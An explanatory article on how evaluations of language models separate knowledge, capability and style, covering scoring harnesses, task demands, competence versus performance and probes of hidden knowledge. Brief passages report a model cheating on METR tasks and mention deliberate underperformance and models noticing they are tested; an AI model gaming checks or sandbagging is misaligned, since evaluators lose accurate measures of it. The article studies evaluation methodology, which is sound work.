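# Distinguishing Knowledge, Capability and Style in Evaluations of Language Models

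## What do knowledge, capability and style mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and such models run the chat assistants people use for questions, programming and writing. Developers, researchers and regulators judge the models largely by evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on what information the model has stored, how well it applies that information and how it presents the answer. Evaluators call these knowledge, capability and style, and a single score does not show which of them raised or lowered it. The distinction matters because a model that lacks a fact needs a source to consult, while a model that states the fact in a form the scoring program cannot read may need only a better scoring program.

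### How a model is trained and scored

Training begins with pre-training, which produces a base model. Developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The book's sample sentences show why prediction teaches more than grammar. To complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", a network has to learn a fact about literature, and to complete "The square root of 4 is", it has to learn some arithmetic. Learning to predict the next word therefore puts both facts and skills into the same parameters.

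A base model continues text, so it can be just as likely to follow a question with another question as with an answer. Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the common sequence, in which supervised fine-tuning trains the model on curated answers and preference optimization then trains it on rankings of candidate answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Supervised fine-tuning can use few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and answers, and crowd workers rated its replies equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues inferred that pre-training supplies almost all of a model's knowledge, a hypothesis that is still disputed.

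What the network computes at each step is a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the words "so long and thanks for" give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws a token according to these chances, adds it to the text and runs the network again; once "all" is in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77. Multiplying along the way gives the probability of a whole string, here 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34 for "all the". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, add a detail that matters for testing. Strictly, the network puts out a raw score *z* for each token, and a separate step, usually the softmax function, converts the scores into probabilities:

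$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The tester chooses the temperature *T*. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens, so the same parameters can produce a right answer on one draw and a wrong one on the next.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and reads off the answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed tasks, in which the model picks from given options, from open tasks, in which it writes something new. For a multiple-choice question, the harness either reads the option letter that the model printed or picks whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. Exact match compares a short answer with a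 stored reference, often after stripping capitals and punctuation. For a programming task, the harness runs the model's code on prepared inputs and checks the outputs, which programmers call unit testing. Where no reference answer exists, people may vote between two answers to the same prompt, or another language model, called a model judge, may grade or compare answers. Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same family as the model under test, because such judges tend to favour answers from their own family. They also note that the order of the two answers can affect the choice.

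### The terms

The scoring rule can hide differences between answers. Suppose we ask four models how many 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol a healthy adult may take in 24 hours. The usual limit is 4 grams, or eight tablets. The first model replies "8". The second gives a long table of tablet strengths and age groups, with eight in the right row. The third answers twelve, and the fourth declines to answer and recommends a pharmacist. An exact-match scorer whose reference answer is "8" gives a point to the first reply and none to the other three.

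The bare number and the table give the same answer but differ in style. Style means the features of an answer that can change while its content stays the same: length, layout, tone and wording. Format is the part of style that a test or a program prescribes, such as an option letter, a number in a box or JSON (a notation that software can read). The model could answer "twelve" because it lacks the knowledge, if its parameters hold a limit of 6 grams, or because it lacks a capability, if they hold the right limit but it got the division wrong. The refusal comes from the model's disposition, which is its tendency to answer, guess, hedge, refuse or deceive. It doesn't show whether the model could have got to eight.

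Knowledge is information stored in a model's parameters that it can use to answer a question. Researchers have often credited a model with a fact as soon as it completes one sentence correctly. But Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and yet give Hamburg for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". It helps to distinguish encoding, which means storing a fact in the parameters whether or not ordinary questions bring it out, from recall, which means producing the fact when a question calls for it. The model in this example may encode the right capital and fail to recall it under the second wording, or it may have guessed the first time. Two of the philosophical accounts that Fierro and colleagues survey exclude lucky guesses, one because a guess is not a belief and the other because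 it has no justification, but exact-match scoring would still count a guess of "Berlin" as correct.

The distinction between knowledge and capability resembles one that Gilbert Ryle drew in the 1940s between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, he thought that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever. His distinction only partly fits a language model, because recalling a fact is itself something the model does. Producing "Berlin" is a computation that can succeed on one wording of a question and fail on another. One form of Ryle's argument makes a similar point about people, starting from the premise that anyone who uses a known fact also draws on know-how for using it. Opponents reply that using a fact may be closer to a reflex than to an action. Whoever is right about people, a tester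 who puts questions to a model cannot examine its knowledge without also testing a small capability. Ryle also held that know-how comes in degrees and knowledge of a fact does not, but a model's recall does come in degrees, because the model gives the right answer some probability between 0 and 1.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They keep the quotation marks because they take no position on whether a model is an agent. They identify the model with the bare function that turns tokens into scores, and they treat the temperature, the prompt wrapped around each question, the content filters and any tools as background conditions. A complete claim about capability therefore has to state those conditions. Performance is only what a model did on a given test under that test's conditions. Elicitation is the prompting,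 tools, sampling or extra training that testers use to bring out the best performance a model can give. Task demands are whatever a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as printing a lone digit in the tablet question. The old debate over competence and performance is about how far a failure counts against a capability.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If examiners show him only Yuan vases, his successes are evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Validity also depends on how closely the test resembles the conditions in which the model will be used. A model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies needs a test with many such reviews.

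Disposition overlaps with what other researchers call propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference mathematically. In its model, more capability always raises the chance of success, while a propensity has a range of suitable levels for each task, and success becomes less likely above or below that range. In one example, a system biased towards red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, the system can be much more biased and still choose correctly. The paper measures such tendencies with deliberately easy questions, so that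 a wrong choice points to the tendency rather than a lack of ability. One of the tendencies it measures is making claims about things the system does not know, which directly affects test scores.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count stylistic preferences among the propensities, and the line between style and propensity is not sharp. A habit of writing long answers is a tendency of the model, but the length of any one answer is style. The answer "Eight, I think" is harder to classify. "I think" looks like tone, but it also indicates how far to rely on the number, and a model that adds it to every answer has a disposition to hedge.

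### One score with three possible causes

The cost of leaving the causes mixed shows up in simple arithmetic. Say that a recorded success on the tablet question, and on others like it, requires that the model have the fact, use it correctly and put the answer in an acceptable form. Model A has the fact with a chance of 0.65 and manages the use and the form with a chance of 0.95 each. Its expected score is 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 58.7%. Model B has its 0.65 at the use of the fact, and Model C has it at the form. Multiplication ignores order, so all of them score 58.7%. They come apart only when a tester removes one obstacle at a time, which amounts to raising one of the chances to 1:

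| Model and its weak point | As tested | Fact supplied | Correct use supplied | Any readable form accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: having the fact | 58.7% | 90.3% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| B: using the fact | 58.7% | 61.8% | 90.3% | 61.8% |
| C: form of the answer | 58.7% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 90.3% |

Model A needs a drug manual, and its score should rise substantially if it is tested with one. The manual would do little for Model B, which needs training or help with the calculation. Similarly, in a story Ryle borrowed from Lewis Carroll, a student who cannot see that a conclusion follows is given the missing rule as another premise and still cannot see it. Model C would already be useful to a nurse who reads its answers, but even with the manual it would fail in a dispensing program that accepts only a bare number. The 58.7% score alone does not show which of the models the manual would help.

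Multiplying in this way assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody scores by luck. Neither assumption holds exactly. If half the questions are easy, with every chance at 1, and Model A's chances on the hard half are 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90, the averages are still 0.65, 0.95 and 0.95. But the score is 62.2%, because the failures are concentrated on the same questions. A tester can avoid this error by measuring each chance only on questions where the earlier steps succeeded, which makes the product exact. The forecasts in the table would still be uncertain, since a model may handle the facts it has better than the rarer ones a manual would supply. Guessing changes the scores more. If a model picks at random among four options whenever it has not worked out the answer, Models A and B rise to 67.7% and Model C only to 60.2%. The scores no longer match because a lucky guess can make up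 for a missing fact or a wrong calculation, but not for an answer that the software cannot read.

Similar overall performance can also conceal differences between real systems. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) reports systems with similar overall performance but very different levels of ability and bias. In *FAC2E*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models write out what knowledge a question called for, then how it applied to the case, then the answer, and scored each step. The last step is solving the problem, so the scores don't separate out form. Many of the models had trouble applying knowledge. Wang and colleagues tried adding relevant knowledge to the prompt, which brought the base model LLaMA 2 to about 90% of the performance of its post-trained version. By the arithmetic above, that should hardly help a model whose only weakness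 is using what it knows. Perhaps the model was also failing to recall the knowledge, or the added text partly showed how to apply it.

### Hard cases at the borders

A feature of a text is style if it could change while the content stayed the same, but layout is sometimes part of the content. In one common way of writing logical proofs, indentation marks which lines depend on an assumption. Under "assume that *n* is even", an indented line may correctly state that the square of *n* is divisible by 4. Without the indentation, the line would mean that the square of every whole number is divisible by 4, which is false. A grader who ignored all layout as style would pass the incorrect proof. Bold headings in the same proof are style because they could be removed without changing the content.

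The length of a summary can likewise reflect capability or style, and only the purpose of the task determines which. A thirty-page summary of a forty-page contract may contain no errors and still be poor, because the skill being tested is choosing what to leave out. Cutting it to one page would change its content. But if two one-page summaries keep the same points and one has forty more words of courtesies, the extra length is style, and a grader who rewards it is measuring something other than that skill.

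Chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, can change the answer even though it looks like a matter of presentation. Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can influence the answer that follows. An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. Zhou and colleagues began many of the answers in their training examples by acknowledging the question. This uniform format generally improved the model's performance, and they suspected that it helped the model to form a chain of thought. Longer reasoning does not always improve the answers, though. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports experiments on a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, in which prompts resembling an examination lengthened the written reasoning by hundreds to thousands of characters, while accuracy improved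 modestly at best and not consistently. The same kind of text can thus belong to capability in one test and to style in another, and a tester can find out which by removing the steps and checking whether the answers change.

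## When does a failed task show that a model lacks the ability?

A model that loses points on the tablet question may still have both the fact and the arithmetic. Even so, people commonly go straight from a failed test to a missing ability. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. The model failed the task.
2. The task demanded nothing beyond the ability in question.
3. The model was trying to do the task.
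4. Therefore the model lacks the ability.

A model can be marked wrong on a single item because of an unlucky draw, an ambiguous question or a program that misreads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats one failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, and looks for failures that recur across a group of similar items. Repetition makes bad luck a less likely explanation. A model that answers correctly four times in five will fail a single draw 20% of the time, but it will get ten or more wrong out of twenty only about 0.3% of the time. Repetition does not help with an ambiguous question or a faulty program, which can cause the same error on every attempt.

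### Competence and performance

Most of the dispute concerns the premise that the task required only the ability being tested, a dispute that is older than language models. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. For example, someone can lose track of a long sentence in a noisy room and still know English grammar.

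Performance can be a misleading sign of competence, whether it is good or bad. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a well-prepared student who fails from anxiety. They also restate the distinction so that it doesn't depend on a human notion of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Competence in this sense is close to capability, but a claim about capability has to state its conditions, and "ideal" doesn't specify them.

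In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. According to Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), he argued that such comparisons are fair only if experimenters control the conditions under which both perform. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where this changed the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

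### What a test demands besides the ability

Hu and Levy tested the argument on language models. A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", and a tester with access to the probabilities can compare them. Alternatively, the tester can quote the words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The model then needs the same preference, but it must also interpret the question and report the preference in its answer. Hu and Levy call this extra skill metalinguistic judgement.

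Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with prompting it for an answer. They tested six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3.5. The tests included 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and 735 pairs in which only one sentence was grammatical. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best score, though the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words better when instructed to. The answers to prompts also agreed less with the probabilities as the task and wording moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted judgement is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule of language. Their preferred test isn't always possible, because developers can restrict access to the probabilities, as OpenAI did for one of its models.

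The gap between how a model answers prompts and what its internal states encode can be large. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested base and chat versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a prompt asked which of two sentences was better English, the models averaged 56.1% on syntax, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states scored 97% at telling the good sentences from the bad. The two figures use different measures, so the 41-point difference is only a rough guide. The classifier was also trained on labelled sentences and may pick up a distinction that the model itself never uses. The paper also argues that string probabilities understate competence, because those scores fell between the other two, but this follows only if the internal states are the true measure.

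Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked which models' scores fall most when a test demands more than the ability it is meant to measure. They took the idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can say the word, so a test that requires speech would miss what they understand. If models are similar, added demands should lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones.

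Hu and Frank ran 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters through a more and a less demanding test in each of four domains. One of the trick questions gives $13 as the total price of a chair and a coat, adds that the chair is $10 dearer, and asks for the price of the coat. The answer that comes to mind is $3, and the correct one is $1.50. Where answers were right or wrong, they measured the gap between the two tests in log odds:

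$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>low</sub> is accuracy on the less demanding test and *p*<sub>high</sub> is accuracy on the more demanding one. A model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 60% when the demands drop has a gap of 1.25, and one whose accuracy rises from 80% to 90% has a gap of 0.81. For word prediction, the gap is the difference in the log probability of the right word. The *p*-values below give the chance of seeing a link at least this strong between model size and gap if no link existed.

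| Domain | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Does the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Yes (*p* = 0.009) |
| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the correct and the intuitive answer | Not significant |
| Last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
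| Grammar | Say which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (*p* = 0.046) |

The same thing happened during training. Across ten snapshots of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the less demanding tests showed ability at analogies and word prediction earlier. In the Pythia family, however, the gaps between more and less demanding tests changed little with model size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia's training set was much smaller.

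Guessing may account for part of the result. A model that can't answer the coat question will still pick $1.50 over $3 about half the time, but it will hardly ever write $1.50 without being shown the options. It would therefore show a very large gap between the two methods even if it had no hidden ability. The grammar test and word prediction both avoid this problem, because a guesser scores 50% on the grammar test under either method, and word prediction doesn't involve choosing between options. Both results support Hu and Frank's claim, but the word-prediction result supports it more strongly.

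### Obstacles that are not part of the test

Even a test with no extra demands can miss an ability. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything that lowers performance but isn't part of the competence being tested. Task demands are one kind. The others are computational bottlenecks, where the model can't do enough processing to reach the answer, and mechanistic interference, where another process inside the network keeps the model from using the ability.

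One example of a bottleneck comes from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can run the same layers repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few passes the model favored "jars", but after more passes, with the same sentence and parameters, it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". Ordinary models get extra processing mainly by writing out intermediate steps, so a test that allows only an immediate answer can create the same bottleneck.

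The evidence for interference comes from small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues found that a network could already contain a general method while memorised answers to its training examples still lowered its accuracy on new sums. Accuracy rose once further training had removed the memorised answers. Inferring a missing ability from a failed test therefore requires a broader premise, that nothing else caused the failure.

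### What "trying" could mean for a model

It is less obvious what counts as a model trying. David Hume proposed that a person is able to do something if they would succeed if they tried. Harding and Sharadin build their account of capability on this simple idea, but they replace trying with a condition on the model's output. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

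They propose a test for whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and only then. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24 and the model still prints 57, it was repeating a number, not adding. The test can also identify a genuine failure. A model might answer 58 to "23 + 34", 58 again to "the sum of 23 and 34", and 59 to "24 + 34". Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they are directed at addition, and the errors count against the model.

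Harding and Sharadin propose asking a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that were not directed at the task, and measuring how often the rest succeed. This could excuse too many failures. If a model answers 57 when a sum is written with a plus sign and 61 when the same sum is written with "the sum of", it is reacting to wording, so its answers are discarded. But a weak grasp of addition would produce the same inconsistency. And if nearly all the outputs are discarded, the model may count as succeeding whenever it tries on the basis of very few attempts.

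This problem has a well-known human version. A person with a horror of red sweets would manage to pick one up if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can do it. Harding and Sharadin reply that the evidence weakens as a tester discards more outputs, and that the tester may then need to look at the model's internal states. Refusal and deliberate underperformance are simpler cases, because the model may have the right answer available and produce something else.

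### Katzir's objection

The linguist Roni Katzir denies that language models have a gap between competence and performance. In a passage that Hu and Levy quote, he writes that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". A person who gets a verb wrong in a long sentence can often correct it with more time. A model's parameters and the preceding text, however, fix its probabilities for the next word, and the model computes those probabilities in full every time. On this view, nothing like tiredness or distraction keeps the model from using what it has learned.

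Hu and Levy answer that competence and performance can still be distinguished in a model. They identify competence with the information in the probabilities a model gives to sentences, and performance with its response to a prompt. A model can favour "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still fail to report this when asked. The evidence is against Katzir's other claim, that more time and resources do not help a model. Huginn improved with more passes, and Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which reasoning models did better on hard mathematics and science questions when they could write more before answering.

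Katzir could reply that a prompt with written steps is a new input, and that the model's behaviour on the old input still shows its competence there. He would be right that a model that reliably fails on one exact prompt, under fixed settings, can't do the task under those conditions. But the claim that a model cannot reason about grammar is broader, and supporting it requires results from other conditions as well.

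### When an excuse is fair

If a task's hidden demands count as an explanation for failure, someone defending a model can propose such a demand for every failure. For example, Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that scores dropped when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop. But people also have to keep track of positions in the scrambled alphabet, and one could say that a general grasp of analogy consists of coping with an unfamiliar order.

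Anyone who blames a model's failure on some other demand of the task, rather than a missing ability, should identify that demand, lower it and show that the score rises. The score on a control task, similar in form but with a different correct answer, should not change. Without the control, we couldn't tell whether the change removed an obstacle or merely pushed the model towards the expected answer.

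A study of false-belief tests shows why the control matters. In the classic story, a boy named Maxi sees chocolate go into a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who understands that Maxi's belief is now false says he will look in the blue cupboard. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 17 models 192 versions of such stories. In half, the character was absent for the move, and in the other half the character saw it and so had a true belief. The final sentence had two wordings, roughly "Maxi goes to get the chocolate from the" and "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the". The researchers counted the location with the higher probability as the model's answer.

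The wording with "thinks" looks like the easier one, since it asks about the belief outright. On the false-belief stories alone, it seems to uncover a hidden ability. These are the scores of four OLMo 2 base models:

| Model size | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
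| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model rises to 93.8% on false beliefs, above the 83% that people scored in earlier research. But it falls from 89.6% to 18.8% on true beliefs, and its average over both drops from 71.9% to 56.3%. The new wording made the model more likely to choose the place where the object no longer was. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may well be untrue, so the word is a hint that the belief is mistaken.

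To check this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues computed the average difference between the internal states of the post-trained 7-billion-parameter model under the two wordings. Adding that difference to the model's internal states while it read the "goes" versions raised its false-belief score and lowered its true-belief score. They conclude only that the learned pattern can help or hinder the models' social reasoning, not that the models have none. Across the 17 models, the effect was weaker in those trained to follow instructions and stronger in those trained for reasoning.

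Hu and Frank's grammar test has a similar safeguard. They ask each question twice, swapping the order of the sentences, so a model that always answered "1" would gain nothing. With such safeguards, a failure can be strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If the test is so demanding that an able model passes only 40% of the time, and an unable one passes 5% of the time by luck, a failure lowers the chance that the model is able from 50% to 39%. If an able model would pass 95% of the time, the same failure lowers it to 5%. The second case applies when a defender of the model has removed the demand they blamed for the failure and seen no improvement. They then need a new reason to believe the model has the ability.

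### Successes need the same care

A pass can mislead for the same reasons as a failure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that she would expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and the model still answered that she would expect chocolate. One possible defence is that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. If that explains the error, the model should do better when the story states that she looked at the popcorn.

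On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it works from at each step.

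The lower score doesn't show that Astra can't solve the other 37%, because the same model solved nearly all of them with different software around it. It is harder to decide whether the higher score belongs to the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as a model plus its harness, so by their definition the foundation tested two agents. Carro and colleagues would list tools and token limits separately, as part of the context in which a system is tested. Harding and Sharadin treat the choice as a convention. In their view, software that stays the same in every evaluation can count as part of the model, while very elaborate software is best regarded as creating a new model. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, since the Standard harness does not favour any one company. For someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's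 own software, 99.9% is the more relevant figure if the work resembles the benchmark.

The other case is when the model cheats. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs where the model cheated. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which the run doesn't show. Harding and Sharadin would discard the run, because by their test the output was directed at passing the check rather than doing the task. But discarding these runs could bias the result, because the tasks on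 which a model cheats may be harder than the rest. METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which two of the three values far exceed.

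## What does it take for a model to know a fact?

A single answer to a short factual question, right or wrong, shows little about whether a model knows the fact, even though the question needs no tools and very little working. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that the output can change with the wording of the question and with the way the software picks tokens. One common method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token, which can miss the most probable full answer. Suppose a model has to name an author. "Paul" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word, but five surnames are equally likely to follow it, so each full name has a probability of 0.1. "Anna" has a probability of 0.4 and is always followed by "Berg". Greedy decoding will name a Paul, even though Anna Berg is four times as likely as any one of the Pauls.

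The direction of the question matters too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but can't answer which famous band played its first gig there. Both questions are about the same fact, but a tester who asked only the second would not credit the model with knowing it.

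### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues treat knowledge of a fact as a matter of degree. They collect plausible answers to a question, pair every correct answer with every wrong one, and count how often a score taken from the model puts the correct answer higher:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

Here *A* is the set of correct answers, *W* is the set of wrong ones and *S* is the score. The bracket equals 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. The full measure, *K*, averages this over different wordings of the question, although the experiment used only one wording per question. A *K* of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

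An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. It can be the probability of the whole answer, with or without an adjustment for length, or the probability that the model gives to "yes" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal score can use the network's intermediate computations. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear classifier, which estimates the probability that an answer is right from a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's internal states. They say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average *K* is clearly higher on an internal score than on any external one.

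They illustrate this with the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, which they put to Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs:

| Candidate | Probability of the answer | Probability of a yes when asked | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
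| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

When candidates are ranked by answer probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong candidate except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none. When the tester asks the model about each candidate, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct. The classifier gets all eight pairs right, although it gives "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance and scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". *K* ignores these margins because it depends only on the order of the scores. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to outputs, instead averages a classifier's scores for the correct answers. Here that average would be 0.27, which would suggest weak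 knowledge even though *K* is perfect.

The experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, each with a single answer that is hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model judge marked the answers, and the researchers added the reference answer if it was missing from the sample. The classifier had a higher *K* than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

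This design puts the probability of the answer at a disadvantage. The model produced the wrong candidates, so they have some probability, while the researchers had to add the reference answer by hand for 64% of questions. Asking the model about each candidate is a fairer comparison, and it gave the best external score in every case. For Llama, this score came fairly close to the classifier's, so Llama could recognise many answers that it was unlikely to produce. Hu and Levy had found the opposite with grammar, where asking a model for its judgement usually did worse than reading its probabilities.

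### Does the classifier find knowledge or add it?

As with He and colleagues' grammar classifier, some of the success may come from the classifier's own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test, and a linear classifier can't have learned who built a particular bus from that many questions about other things. They used training questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the classifier would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and not just detect when the model was unsure.

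*K* compares answers to the same question, so the classifier gains nothing by spotting easy questions, but it could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. In training, the right answers were the model's top choices that exactly matched the reference, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which can produce odd text. A preference for tidy names would therefore help. In the Volvo example, preferring any answer that repeats a word from the question puts "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above the other four and scores 8/8 without any knowledge of buses.

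*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that such clues can account for a classifier's success. On model-generated answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat classifiers that read internal states. The paper also tests a task without these clues, in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and a candidate answer states where it ends up. With long paths, the model's output scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.58, both close to the chance level of 0.5. With short paths, the output scored 0.59 and the classifier 0.70. Internal states can therefore contain more information than the output reveals, even when the text lacks such clues. But none of Gekhman and colleagues' external scores comes from a classifier trained on the text alone, so visible clues may account for part of their 40% gap.

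Similar evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal states and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first classifier was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The internal states therefore carried information about both the correct answer and the model's answer, even when the two differed.

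Gekhman and colleagues also tried to use the hidden knowledge to improve accuracy. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, so most of the possible gain depended on being given the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that needs no classifier and gives the model only the first token of the right answer to complete. The tester also gives it the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally probable beforehand. If the model completes those just as readily, completing the right answer is not evidence that it has stored the fact.

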